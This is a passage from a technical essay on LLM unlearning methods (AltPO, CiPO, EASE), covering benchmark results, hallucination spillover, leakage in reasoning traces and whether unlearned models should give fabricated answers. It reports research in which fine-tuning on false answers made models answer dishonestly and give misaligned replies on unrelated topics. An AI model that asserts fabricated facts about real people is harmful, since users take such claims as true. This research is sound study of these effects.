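In an appendix, Mekala and colleagues agree that this baseline makes the model hallucinate about people outside the forget set, and they say AltPO avoids the problem by also training on the retain set.

The paper does not test AltPO without that term, so the claim rests on the full method's good results. The closest test is gradient ascent, which was run alone and with retain-set training. Model utility started at 0.62.

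| TOFU split | Gradient ascent alone | With retain-set training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The retain term can clearly prevent a great deal of damage. But a third of model utility comes from questions about the retained authors, and the retain term trains the model on the answers to those same questions. It is less clear how well the term protects facts it doesn't include.

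Some evidence comes from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not. The model kept answering the known facts in the training data almost perfectly. Its accuracy on other known facts of the same kinds, which were not in the training data, peaked at 93% and then fell to 78% as it learned the unfamiliar facts. When the researchers trained on known facts alone, accuracy on those left-out facts ended at 96%. Ordinary training on a sample of old knowledge therefore did not protect the rest.

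A retain set may still slow the damage. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) varied the share of unknown facts in the training data. It reports that accuracy fell gradually and then sharply when the known facts stayed in the data, but fell much sooner when unknown facts replaced them.

### The 2026 re-test

Ye and colleagues tested seven methods on RWKU with Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. A method that wrecks a model will also make it forget the target, so they measured how much accuracy each method sacrificed for the forgetting it achieved:

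retain cost = accuracy lost on the retain set / accuracy lost on the forget set.

The retain set consists of RWKU's neighbour questions, so it tests closely related facts, although it is described as unrelated knowledge. For AltPO on Llama-3, accuracy on these facts fell from 0.921 to 0.528, while accuracy on the forget set fell from 0.923 to 0.281. The drop on neighbouring facts was therefore 0.61 times the drop on the forget set (0.393 / 0.642).

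| Method | Llama-3: retained accuracy | Llama-3: retain cost | Mistral: retained accuracy | Mistral: retain cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.921 | – | 0.825 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.793 | 0.28 | 0.584 | 0.45 |
| NPO | 0.731 | 0.33 | 0.650 | 0.51 |
| Refusal training | 0.741 | 0.44 | 0.574 | 0.50 |
| Refusal DPO | 0.689 | 0.49 | 0.684 | 0.58 |
| AltPO | 0.528 | 0.61 | 0.455 | 0.71 |
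| Counterfactual DPO | 0.410 | 0.92 | 0.371 | 0.91 |
| Plain counterfactual tuning | 0.532 | 1.30 | 0.590 | 1.60 |

For refusal DPO on Llama-3, the published cost is 0.54, but the published accuracies give 0.49.

A method that erased everything the model knew would have a retain cost of about 1, because both sets start at nearly the same accuracy. Counterfactual DPO has a retain cost close to that. Plain counterfactual tuning, which trains on false passages with ordinary NLL, does worse, since the model lost more knowledge about the neighbours than about the person it was supposed to forget. Ye and colleagues partly blame contradictions among the false passages, although removing the contradictions did not improve retained accuracy.

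The finding about counterfactual DPO looks solid, because the formula gives almost the same values for the 2024 results. With Jin and colleagues' scores for Llama-3, it gives 0.31 for gradient ascent, 0.34 for NPO, 0.50 for refusal training and 0.94 for counterfactual DPO. The two studies share code, but the later one used LoRA and a different score.

AltPO's damage is harder to compare because AltPO also forgot the most. The ratio of damage to forgetting is a fair comparison only if the two grow in proportion, and damage may well grow faster. If damage grew with the square of forgetting, like the lower bound that Chew and colleagues proved, NPO would have lost about 0.24 in retained accuracy at AltPO's level of forgetting, instead of 0.19. AltPO lost 0.39, so its extra forgetting would explain only about a quarter of the gap between the two methods.

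### Why TOFU and RWKU disagree about AltPO

A loss of 0.39 in retained accuracy is hard to reconcile with an unchanged model utility on TOFU. The most likely reason is that the re-test left out the retain term. Ye and colleagues built on the RWKU code, and their appendix describes AltPO's alternative answers and its use of several per question, but no training on retained data. RWKU provides no such data. The retain term is a standard part of AltPO, and *Distribution Preference Optimization* also lists it when describing the method. If the re-test did omit it, the figure of 0.61 is for AltPO without its usual safeguard. The comparison with gradient ascent and NPO would still be fair, since the RWKU versions of those methods have no retain term either.

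The two benchmarks also test different things. TOFU's retained authors resemble the forgotten ones in style, but no facts connect them. RWKU's neighbours were chosen because they have some connection to the target, so unlearning should damage them first. RWKU's facts also come from pretraining, and such facts seem to take stronger unlearning to remove than facts learned in recent fine-tuning.

Differences in tuning probably also widened the gap. Mekala and colleagues chose AltPO's settings partly to preserve utility, whereas Ye and colleagues mostly used one configuration for all methods, with a single random seed. Ye and colleagues may have trained AltPO harder than necessary, which would be consistent with its very low forget-set accuracy.

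Running AltPO on RWKU with a retain set would show how much each of these differences matters, but someone has to build the set first. *GONE* (2026) built one for its own method by pooling 3,000 examples from RWKU's tests of general ability, reasoning, truthfulness, factuality and fluency. Those tests then measure side effects poorly, because the model has trained on material from them. A better retain set would use facts about neighbours that never appear in the evaluation.

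### Hallucination spillover

The damage so far concerns facts close to the target. Ye and colleagues also looked for harm further away and called it hallucination spillover. It occurs when training on false answers about some people makes a model more likely to answer wrongly on unrelated subjects. They measured it with HaluEval, a collection of general user queries with truthful and hallucinated responses, and defined

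hallucination cost = fall in the non-hallucination rate / accuracy lost on the forget set.

Two of the published Llama-3 figures do not match this definition. The table corrects them from 0.50 to 0.47 for counterfactual DPO and from 1.24 to 1.09 for plain counterfactual tuning. The corrections do not change the ranking.

| Method | Llama-3: non-hallucination rate | Llama-3: cost | Mistral: non-hallucination rate | Mistral: cost |
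|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.708 | – | 0.819 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.657 | 0.11 | 0.772 | 0.09 |
| NPO | 0.662 | 0.08 | 0.795 | 0.07 |
| Refusal training | 0.851 | −0.35 | 0.764 | 0.11 |
| Refusal DPO | 0.918 | −0.44 | 0.715 | 0.43 |
| AltPO | 0.454 | 0.40 | 0.566 | 0.49 |
| Counterfactual DPO | 0.449 | 0.47 | 0.335 | 0.97 |
| Plain counterfactual tuning | 0.382 | 1.09 | 0.706 | 0.77 |

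On Llama-3, AltPO lowered the non-hallucination rate by 0.254 and NPO lowered it by 0.046. Both kinds of refusal training raised the rate, which Ye and colleagues attribute to over-refusal. A model that declines to answer cannot state a falsehood, so it scores well on this measure without being more useful. On Mistral, however, refusal training lowered the rate.

In HaluEval, models usually judge whether a given response contains a hallucination, and the paper does not explain how its rate was obtained from the benchmark. If the models were judging responses rather than writing their own, a lower rate would mean they were worse at detecting hallucinations, which is not quite the same as inventing more. A general bias toward one answer, like the tendency to say yes that Sun and colleagues observed, could also distort the results of a judging task. The halved TriviaQA score in the 2024 study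 is easier to interpret because the models had to produce the answers themselves.

### A habit of inventing, or general damage?

Ye and colleagues believe that training on made-up answers teaches the model to make things up more generally, just as refusal training can teach a model to decline harmless questions. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have damaged the model's knowledge, and the model fills the gaps with plausible guesses.

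Damage from unlearning can be enough to make a model invent facts. In an example from Jin and colleagues, several models were trained to forget the businessman Mark Cuban and then asked about Broadcast.com, a company he sold to Yahoo for $5.7 billion. The model trained with gradient ascent, which was not trained on false answers, put the price at $4.4 billion and gave a wrong former name for the company. The model trained with counterfactual DPO gave the right price but also got the former name wrong.

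But damage to neighbouring facts does not seem to explain all of the increase in hallucination. On Mistral, gradient ascent, refusal training and plain counterfactual tuning all lowered retained accuracy by about the same amount, between 0.235 and 0.251. The non-hallucination rate on HaluEval fell by 0.047 with gradient ascent and 0.055 with refusal training, but about twice as much, 0.113, with counterfactual tuning, which trains the model on falsehoods. The comparison uses single runs, and the extra drop is modest.

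The 2024 results suggest the same thing. Counterfactual DPO lowered Llama-3's score by less than two points on MMLU but by nearly 28 on TriviaQA. The model could still pick the right answer from a list, but it often failed to produce one unaided. A model that had lost its knowledge should do badly on both tests, so this one may instead have learned to invent answers, although the tests cover different facts. NPO also lowered the TriviaQA score by 12 points without training on any false answers, so a habit of inventing cannot explain the whole drop.

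Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, saw a similar split in a more controlled setting. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The model then answered new questions in the same field wrongly, but still gave the true answers higher probability in multiple-choice tests. Its internal activations also shifted toward dishonesty and overconfidence, while its general abilities mostly held up. This looks much more like a change in behaviour than a loss of knowledge.

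More worryingly, the models also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, meaning answers that an automatic grader found harmful or otherwise concerning. These made up 4% of answers after training on slightly wrong mathematics and more than 60% after training on the most absurd mathematics. The trivia data included wrong answers ranging from the Eiffel Tower being in Madrid to its floating in the Gulf of Mexico. Good alternative answers are more like the Madrid one, so they should do less of this kind of harm.

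Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also taught the model false facts about 12 recent events, one at a time. In one version, they generated the training answers by instructing a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. In the other, they gave it a coherent story of a world in which the falsehood was true. They removed these instructions before training. The coherent story caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. In the version without a story, misalignment correlated at 0.96 with how strongly the model still represented the true fact internally.

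If this carries over to unlearning, a method that adds a new answer without removing the old one should have the worst side effects. Plain counterfactual tuning does not penalise the old answer, and it increased hallucination the most on Llama-3, though not on Mistral. The result also supports giving each forgotten person one consistent false biography. However, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test DPO, and misalignment is not the same as hallucination.

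Even when training text is true, its effect seems to depend on whether it matches what the model has already learned. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared training on correct reference text with training on text that a model had generated and itself rated as factual. The model's own text improved factual accuracy more. Alternative answers are the opposite case, because the developer chooses them to contradict what the model has learned.

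### Interference between similar subjects

Experiments by Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the harm to neighbours comes from resemblance between invented and real names, rather than from a habit of answering without knowledge. They taught a model the countries of invented places. Some places had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. Both sets trained the model to answer confidently about unfamiliar places, so the habit should have done equal harm. After 10,000 invented facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 10.3 points with the name-like places and 2.1 points with the codes. After a million, it had fallen by 39 points and at most 4 points, respectively.

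Their explanation is that a model stores a fact by linking a vector k for the subject to a vector u for the answer. Training on the answer a for a subject f also changes the score of any answer y for another subject h, by approximately

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_f, k_h⟩,

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average answer vector under the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Suppose a developer trains a model to place Stephen King's birth in Beijing. This also pushes the birthplace of his son, the writer Joe Hill, toward Beijing, and the push is stronger the more similarly the model represents the two men. A random code overlaps with almost nothing, so learning about it does little harm.

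This fits the heavy losses on RWKU's neighbours well but explains the fall on TriviaQA less well, since most trivia has little to do with the forgotten person. It also cannot rule out a habit of contradicting known facts, because the model had no earlier beliefs about Bergadena. Interference with facts near the target, combined with a weaker habit of inventing answers on more distant topics, would explain most of the results.

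A new fact can also leak into unrelated contexts. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) shows this effect, which it calls priming, using 1,320 short texts. For example, a model that had just learned about Beijing might start placing other people there. Ye and colleagues report only the rates of wrong answers, but researchers could check the answers themselves for leakage. Frequent reuse of the invented details would point to leakage, while new inventions would point to a general habit of making things up.

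*How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* describes two methods that reduced priming by 50% to 95%, one that rewrites the training text and one that discards some of the weight updates. To limit interference, a developer can instead restrict how the weights change. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) points out that an alternative answer specifies what the model should say but not which weights may change to produce it. A null-space constraint permits only changes that have no effect on a chosen set of inputs, so the overlap term in the formula above is zero for those inputs.

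Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for departing from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the drop in performance on known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. Penalising changes to the weights helped much less. In unlearning, the earlier copy would still give the old answers, so the penalty would have to apply only to retained data. Kaplan and colleagues also applied it to the new facts, and it may work less well without them.

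## Does the method work on models that reason before answering?

A reasoning model writes out its thinking, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. If unlearning changes only the answer, the old fact can still appear in the trace. In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) asked an unlearned model what had inspired Kalkidan Abera, one of TOFU's invented authors, to write about health. In its trace, the model described her as Ethiopian and named one of her books, although the question mentioned neither. A reasoning model also uses its trace to write the final answer, so a fact in the trace can lead it back to the old answer.

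Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, used RMU, which scrambles a model's internal representations, to try to remove hazardous knowledge from a reasoning model. Judging by the final answers, this appeared to work, but an AI judge found that 19.7% of the reasoning traces still contained relevant knowledge, ruled out wrong options or pointed to the right one. AltPO replaces only answers, so using it on a reasoning model would require replacing the trace as well.

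### A version of TOFU with reasoning

Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, added a reasoning trace to each of TOFU's 4,000 question-answer pairs. GPT-4o first rewrote every question to ask about a famous real author, and DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, answered the new questions. GPT-4o then wrote traces for the invented authors in the style of DeepSeek-R1's. Later methods for reasoning models, including *STaR* (2026), use the same benchmark. It has three main scores, all from 0 to 1:

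- **Model utility** is a harmonic mean of four measures on the retain set, real authors and world facts. They are word overlap with the correct answer, similarity in meaning to the model's reply before unlearning, agreement with the correct answer according to a small classifier, and variety of words. This differs from TOFU's score of the same name.
- **Answer-level forgetting** subtracts the first three measures from 1 on the forget set and takes their harmonic mean.
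- **Reasoning-level forgetting** matches each step of the original trace with the most similar step of the new one. It combines their differences in wording and meaning with GPT-4o's rating of how much of the fact the new trace reveals.

Yoon and colleagues tried three kinds of refusal training on the 1% split. The first left the trace out of the training and replaced only the answer. The second replaced both with a flat refusal. The third, Reasoned IDK, used a trace containing hesitant reasoning about the question, ending in an admission of ignorance.

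| What the model learned to write | Answer-level forgetting | Reasoning-level forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in the answer only | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Flat refusal in both | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Hesitant reasoning, then a refusal | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Changing only the answer left the reasoning trace almost untouched. Training only on the trace isn't enough either, according to *GUARD*, a September 2026 method that trains reasoning models to reason their way to a natural refusal. It is unrelated to the 2025 paper of the same name. On the 5% split, answer-level forgetting was 0.84 with the full method but 0.36 when an early stage of training covered only the trace.

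### How CiPO works

CiPO, which Li and colleagues published in April 2026, replaces the trace and the answer with false ones. It has five steps:

1. **Write a false answer.** The model does this itself, following the strict prompt described earlier.
2. **Write a trace that leads to it.** The prompt gives the model the question and the false answer, which it labels as true, and asks for short, confident reasoning that arrives there.
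3. **Warm up.** Train on the false traces and answers with ordinary NLL, together with the retain set.
4. **Collect fresh rejected examples.** Have the current model answer every forget-set question. Whatever it writes becomes the rejected example, and the false trace and answer from the first two steps remain the preferred one.
5. **Train on the pairs for one epoch.** Add NLL on the preferred examples and on the retain set, then return to step 4.

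Li and colleagues report five epochs of training, with a warm-up of three or five epochs. A five-epoch warm-up would leave no time for steps 4 and 5 if it counted toward the five epochs of training, so it presumably doesn't count.

The false trace for Shun-Lin Kao, the author the model invented to replace Wei-Jun Chen, reads much like the original. The model writes that Kao "comes to mind", confirms his birth date and chooses him, as it had chosen Chen.

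However, the second prompt doesn't show the model the true answer or tell it to avoid facts about forgotten authors. Longer text also leaves more room for such facts, like the title of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's book in Kao's trace.

### The SimPO loss

CiPO compares the two outputs with SimPO, a relative of DPO. Let c be the preferred trace and answer together, r the rejected ones, and |c| and |r| their lengths in tokens. The lead of the preferred output is the difference between their average log-probabilities per token:

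Δ = log p(c | x) / |c| − log p(r | x) / |r|.

The loss is

L = −log σ(βΔ − γ),

where β sets the scale and γ is a margin that the preferred output should win by. The push on the weights is proportional to σ(γ − βΔ), so it falls to half its maximum when Δ reaches γ/β and then fades.

Dividing by length matters more for traces than for short answers. Suppose a rejected output has 400 tokens and each becomes about 10% less likely, a loss of 0.1 nats per token. In AltPO's loss, this adds 40 nats to the margin. At β = 0.1, that alone cuts the weight on the gradient to about 4% of its initial value, although the model could still easily write the old trace. SimPO divides by length, so the same change adds only 0.1 to Δ.

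SimPO's loss, like DPO's, can fall while both the preferred and rejected outputs become less likely. The NLL term in step 5 counteracts this by directly raising the probability of the false trace and answer.

### Why collect fresh rejected examples?

A model can reveal the same fact in many traces. If training always rejects the original trace, the model may stop writing it but reveal the fact in other words. With fresh examples each round, the new wording becomes the next rejected example, so training acts on what the model currently writes.

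A drawback is that CiPO doesn't check whether the fresh output contains the old fact. If the model already writes a harmless made-up output that differs from the preferred one, training makes that output less likely too. If the model writes exactly the preferred output, Δ is zero whatever the weights are, so the comparison has no effect. AltPO, by contrast, penalizes the true answer throughout training, even after the model has stopped giving it.

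### Results on R-TOFU

Li and colleagues tested CiPO on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model they had fine-tuned on R-TOFU. The table shows results for the 10% split. GSM8K is a set of school-level maths problems used to test whether the model can still reason. R²MU, which Wang and colleagues developed from RMU, pushes the model's internal representations of unwanted reasoning toward random values and is meant to preserve those for mathematical reasoning.

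| Method | Model utility | Answer-level forgetting | Reasoning-level forgetting | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.721 | 0.136 | 0.052 | 0.617 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0.967 | 1.000 | – |
| NPO | 0.633 | 0.288 | 0.307 | 0 |
| Refusal in the answer only | 0.232 | 0.902 | 0.093 | 0 |
| Flat refusal in both | 0.112 | 0.957 | 0.905 | 0 |
| Reasoned IDK | 0.607 | 0.398 | 0.308 | 0 |
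| R²MU | 0.517 | 0.506 | 0.573 | 0.566 |
| CiPO | 0.663 | 0.554 | 0.447 | 0.588 |

CiPO preserved the most utility and nearly all the model's maths ability. It also made the model forget more than NPO and Reasoned IDK did at both levels. R²MU removed more from the traces than CiPO on this split, but CiPO did better on the two smaller splits.

An answer can score low even when it replaces the fact to be forgotten, so a score of 0.554 doesn't mean that the model forgot 55% of the answers. For example, CiPO's own alternative for Abera's award replaces the International Health Literature Award with the African Union Prize for Literature. Seven of the original answer's 12 words appear in the alternative in the same order, so the word-overlap part of the score is only 0.42. If the similarity in meaning were 0.7 and the classifier found no agreement, the alternative would score about 0.45. Before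 any fine-tuning, when the model had never seen the authors, its word overlap with the true answers was already 0.40. Li and colleagues give no scores for a retain-only model, so we can't tell how close 0.554 and 0.447 are to the ideal.

Broken text also scores well, as gradient ascent's results show. Maccoby and Wang examined this problem by comparing R²MU with their own method, which detects a leaking sentence as the model writes and steers the rest toward a refusal. On 96.2% of the questions in the 10% split, R²MU's output scored as more different from the original trace than their method's coherent refusal did, but R²MU's model had almost always collapsed, in one case repeating a full stop 1,000 times.

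### Did the other methods really destroy reasoning?

The zeros on GSM8K may exaggerate CiPO's large advantage over NPO and refusal training. Li and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model supplied with R-TOFU was already broken. It scored zero on GSM8K, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text was 603, compared with 15 before fine-tuning. They therefore trained their own starting model, which had a perplexity of 52.

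Perplexity was 612 after NPO on the 10% split and between 508 and 566 after the three kinds of refusal training. These values are suspiciously close to the broken model's. The researchers say they used their own model in all later experiments, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. But if those runs started from the supplied model, we can't learn anything about the methods from the zeros.

Other studies disagree about how much damage unlearning does. Wang and colleagues also found that NPO reduced a larger reasoning model's scores to zero on three difficult maths and science tests. In the *GUARD* experiments on the 5% split, however, refusal training lowered accuracy on another maths test only from 0.55 to 0.47, and gradient ascent lowered it to 0.42.

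R²MU's results also vary between studies. Its answer-level forgetting on the 10% split was 0.51 in the CiPO study and 0.93 in *GUARD*, where most of its replies were unusable. The other studies don't include CiPO, so the only evidence for CiPO's lead comes from one group using settings it chose.

### Results on real people

Models learn R-TOFU's facts through fine-tuning, and GPT-4o wrote the benchmark's traces. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second test on facts the model had learned in pretraining, such as Daniel Defoe's year of birth. They selected 260 questions about public figures that the model had answered correctly twice, and randomly assigned half to the forget set and half to the retain set. GPT-4o judged whether answers were correct and rated, from 0 to 1, how much of the true answer each trace revealed.

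| Method | Correct answers, forget set | Leakage in reasoning | Correct answers, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| NPO | 0.37 | No reasoning | 0.23 |
| Refusal in the answer only | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Reasoned IDK | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| R²MU | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| CiPO | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.81 |

After CiPO, the model still answered about 41 of the 130 forget-set questions correctly, down from 104. Leakage in its reasoning traces was still 56% of the original level. Most of the questions are open-ended, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain all of this. The result would be a failure for someone who had asked a company to erase their personal data.

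CiPO's advantage over R²MU in forgetting is also small, at about four questions, but its advantage in retaining answers is clearer. However, CiPO trains on the retain set during unlearning, and the accuracy test appears to use the same questions. The score of 0.81 therefore shows that the model can keep facts it is trained on during unlearning, but not that it keeps other facts about the same people.

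The results on a second model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, were similar. Correct answers on the forget set fell from 0.82 to 0.34 and leakage from 0.87 to 0.48, while retained accuracy fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.74. R²MU did much worse on this model, removing the model's reasoning and most of its retained accuracy.

### Which parts of CiPO matter?

Li and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn on R-TOFU's 1% split. Most importantly, the warm-up alone left utility high but produced almost no forgetting. Learning a false trace and answer did not displace the true ones, much as AltPO's alternative answers had little effect without a penalty on the old answer. Removing the SimPO comparison reduced forgetting the most.

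The other parts helped too:

- **Without the warm-up,** utility and answer-level forgetting both fell substantially. The comparison seems to work better once the model can already write the false traces.
- **Without the NLL term,** the same two scores fell. This fits its role of keeping the preferred outputs likely.
- **With fixed rejected examples,** forgetting was much weaker, which supports the case for collecting new ones in every round.

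The evaluation is missing a test that could expose remaining knowledge. Yoon and colleagues made unlearned models skip their reasoning by inserting an empty trace, or cut it short with a sentence saying little thought was needed. The models often gave the forgotten answers again. A model trained to give flat refusals seemed to have forgotten everything by the fourth epoch, but still reproduced much of the old content when it skipped its reasoning.

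CiPO might have the same weakness. It trains the model to give a false answer after a false trace, and the fresh rejected answers also follow full traces. The loss does not directly lower the probability of the true answer after an empty trace. Li and colleagues did not test this, though doing so would require only a small change to the evaluation.

### Beyond questions and answers

Mekala and colleagues designed AltPO for facts in question-answer form and write that it would need further adaptation for other kinds of data. Li and colleagues report the same limit for CiPO. Both methods compare two replies to one question, but a news article or a novel has no question to reply to. Such a text also contains many connected facts, and a developer may need to remove its exact wording as well as the information.

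Earlier methods trained on false running text. Eldan and Russinovich replaced individual tokens in the Harry Potter books, and the tests on RWKU used whole invented biographies. Mekala and colleagues also describe a 2024 method by Dong and colleagues that targets every noun in a text and trains the model toward its other likely continuations. This method needs no questions, but it chooses each noun separately, so the nouns may not fit together.

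A developer can also turn the text into questions, as *RULE* (2025) does for a Harry Potter collection of 3,045 passages. GPT-4o-mini wrote three question-answer pairs for each passage, and the researchers sampled 841 questions for training. They used refusals as the new answers, but AltPO could use the same questions with invented answers. However, 841 questions don't cover most of the details in the passages, and changing the answers may not stop the model from reciting a passage.

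*Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) works directly on the text. It trains a model on the model's own outputs, so it needs no separately written alternatives. To adapt the method to news, the researchers cut sentences at random points and gave the model the words before the cut. They tried this on 454 sentences to forget and 1,714 to retain, but considered it only a pilot and drew no conclusions.

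Forgetting the content of running text remains difficult for other methods too. *Forget What Comes Next* (November 2026) compared several methods on the news articles in MUSE, an unlearning benchmark built from longer texts. After unlearning with PINT, the paper's own method, the model reproduced the articles word for word no more than a retrained model did, and it kept 91% of its original utility. When the researchers asked questions about the articles, no method both matched the retrained model's forgetting and kept more than two thirds of the model's utility.

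## Should a model that has forgotten give a made-up answer?

Alternative answers teach a model to state falsehoods. The usual defence is that a model without the knowledge would do the same:

1. Unlearning should produce a model that behaves like a retain-only model.
2. A retain-only model often guesses when it doesn't know something.
3. A plausible guess is therefore the faithful result, and it doesn't reveal that the developer removed anything.

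### Is a retain-only model the right aim?

Yoon and colleagues defend the retain-only standard most fully. They accept that removing data can make a model hallucinate more, but expect this when a model loses evidence. In their view, unlearning removes the influence of particular data and does not guarantee that the model's answers are true. A developer who wants the model to decline to answer instead is making a separate policy choice, and should describe and test it as one.

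This is a good argument about what "unlearning" should mean, but it doesn't settle which model a company should release. The standard can also count against made-up answers. If the retain set mentions that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a civil engineer, a retain-only model could give that answer, and Yoon and colleagues hold that a correctly unlearned model should be able to as well. Training the unlearned model to answer "florist" would then move it away from the standard.

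### Would the model guess?

On TOFU, a model that has forgotten would give a made-up answer. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, Cong, Song and colleagues (2026) asked a retain-only model to name the leadership author born in Taipei on 11 May 1991. The correct answer is Hsiao, but the model answered "Chien-Ming Li". Asked for the leadership author whose father is a civil engineer, it answered "Roshni Rahman". However, its training on confident answers about other authors would encourage guessing.

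Small open models also seem to guess without that encouragement. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested models on hazardous biology questions after unlearning the subject with RMU. The models declined only 1.4% of the questions, compared with 1.9% before unlearning.

The strongest current models are less uniform. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* includes AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall scored as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined or only partly answered about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 54. Its accuracy was at most 68%, so it answered at most 14% wrongly and declined or only partly answered at least 18%.

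If a developer retrained one of these models without a person's data, the model might guess when asked about that person, or it might decline to answer. Which reply is faithful depends on how the developer trained the model to handle questions it can't answer, so the second premise holds for some models but not others.

### Does a guess hide the deletion?

A believable guess attracts less attention than gibberish. It also attracts less attention than a refusal if the model normally guesses when asked about people it doesn't know. But if the model normally declines such questions, another refusal reveals nothing, and a confident made-up answer would stand out.

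Whether users notice a made-up answer also depends on how well known the person is. Few could tell if a model gave the wrong occupation for a private person's father. But anyone can check where Stephen King was born, and a model that discusses other novelists accurately but says he was born in Beijing would arouse suspicion.

### Misinformation about real people

Gu, Du and colleagues object to made-up answers as dishonest, because a user is more likely to believe a fabricated fact than an admission of uncertainty. They define an honest unlearned model as one that acknowledges that it doesn't know and keeps to that answer when a user asks again. *BLADE* (2026) makes a similar argument about private, copyrighted and hazardous material. Its method sometimes makes a model produce meaningless tokens, and the paper argues that these are better than a believable wrong answer because the user can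 see that the model has no information. A developer could then replace the tokens with "I don't know".

Neither paper measured whether users were misled. The definition in *Unlearners Can Lie* would also make TOFU's retain-only model dishonest, so the dispute is about whether unlearning should aim to match that model. The concern is still reasonable, because AltPO's prompt requires made-up facts to be plausible but not harmless. A plausible answer about someone's career could include a dismissal or a conviction, and a made-up address or telephone number could belong to someone else.

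The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is also relevant. It requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, and it gives people a right to have false data about them corrected. In a 2024 report on ChatGPT, a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, warned that users are likely to take the chatbot's statements about people as fact. The taskforce said that the accuracy principle applies even though the system generates text by probability. Someone who asked for their data to be erased and then found the model inventing a birthplace for them could therefore have grounds for a second complaint.

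The harm may also extend beyond the forgotten person, since Ye and colleagues found more hallucination on unrelated subjects after this kind of training.

### The replies from AltPO's creators

Mekala and colleagues recognise the risk of misinformation. Their first reply is that training on several alternative answers lowers the model's confidence, so other software can filter out its doubtful answers. They did not test such a filter, which would need a confidence cutoff low enough to let through correct answers about other subjects but high enough to block made-up ones.

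The model trained on five alternatives was less confident than the retain-only model, so at some cutoffs the filter would also give users a refusal where the retain-only model would have guessed. A higher cutoff could block both models' answers, but then the developer has chosen a model that declines, and the argument for making it guess no longer applies.

They also reply that AltPO is only a first step. They leave open whether the final model should say "I don't know" or hallucinate as a retrained model might, and suggest that developers afterwards train the model to behave as they prefer.

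Gu, Du and colleagues tested this two-step approach with other unlearning methods. They removed the hazardous biology knowledge with RMU or a related method called BLUR, then taught the model to decline. After each refusal, they asked a follow-up question to see whether the model would decline again.

| Unlearning method | Training to decline | Declined at first | Declined both times |
|---|---|---|---|
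| RMU | None | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU | Standard refusal training | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU | ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR | ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

ReVa records a model's internal activations on 20 questions that the model declines, extracts a direction associated with declining, and trains the model to produce similar activations on forget-set questions. In tests by the researchers who developed ReVa, more than half of the refusals learned through standard training disappeared at a follow-up question, while almost all refusals survived with BLUR and ReVa.

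These results support the suggestion that a developer can add honest refusals after forgetting. But even the best combination left more than a third of the questions without a refusal, and nobody has tried adding refusals after AltPO. If training on the alternative answers had made the model more likely to invent answers in general, the refusal training would also have to undo that.

### Why any assigned answer can be wrong

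Cong and colleagues raise a deeper objection that applies to refusals as well as made-up answers. Most unlearning methods fix in advance how the model should respond to a forget-set question, such as by declining, spreading its probability evenly or avoiding the old answer. But the right response depends on what the remaining evidence supports, which differs from question to question. A refusal is correct only if a model trained on just the retained data would also refuse.

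They prove a simple bound for methods that suppress a set of answers. Let ρ be the probability that a retain-only model gives to those answers, and α the most that the unlearned model may give them. If α is smaller than ρ, then

distance between the two models' predictions ≥ ρ − α,

where the distance is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of answers. Suppose a question asks for a forgotten author's gender, and a retain-only model gives the true answer a probability of 0.5. A method that pushes this down to 0.01 is wrong by at least 0.49, however plausible its replacement is.

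Cong and colleagues do not discuss AltPO, but the argument also applies to it, because AltPO's loss keeps lowering the true answer's probability too. The error can be large even on an open question if retained data support the true answer.

### EASE subtracts the forget set's contribution

Instead of choosing a new answer, Cong and colleagues try to estimate how much the forget set contributed to each possible answer. Let p₀ be the model before unlearning and p_r the retain-only model. For an answer y to question x, the contribution is

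Δ(y) = log p₀(y | x) − log p_r(y | x).

If the original model gives "civil engineer" a probability of 0.90 and the retain-only model gives it 0.01, Δ is 4.5 nats. If they give "professor" 0.02 and 0.15, Δ is −2.0. Subtracting Δ from the original log-probabilities makes the first answer less likely and the second more likely, and recovers the retain-only model exactly. But nobody knows the retain-only probabilities, p_r, without retraining.

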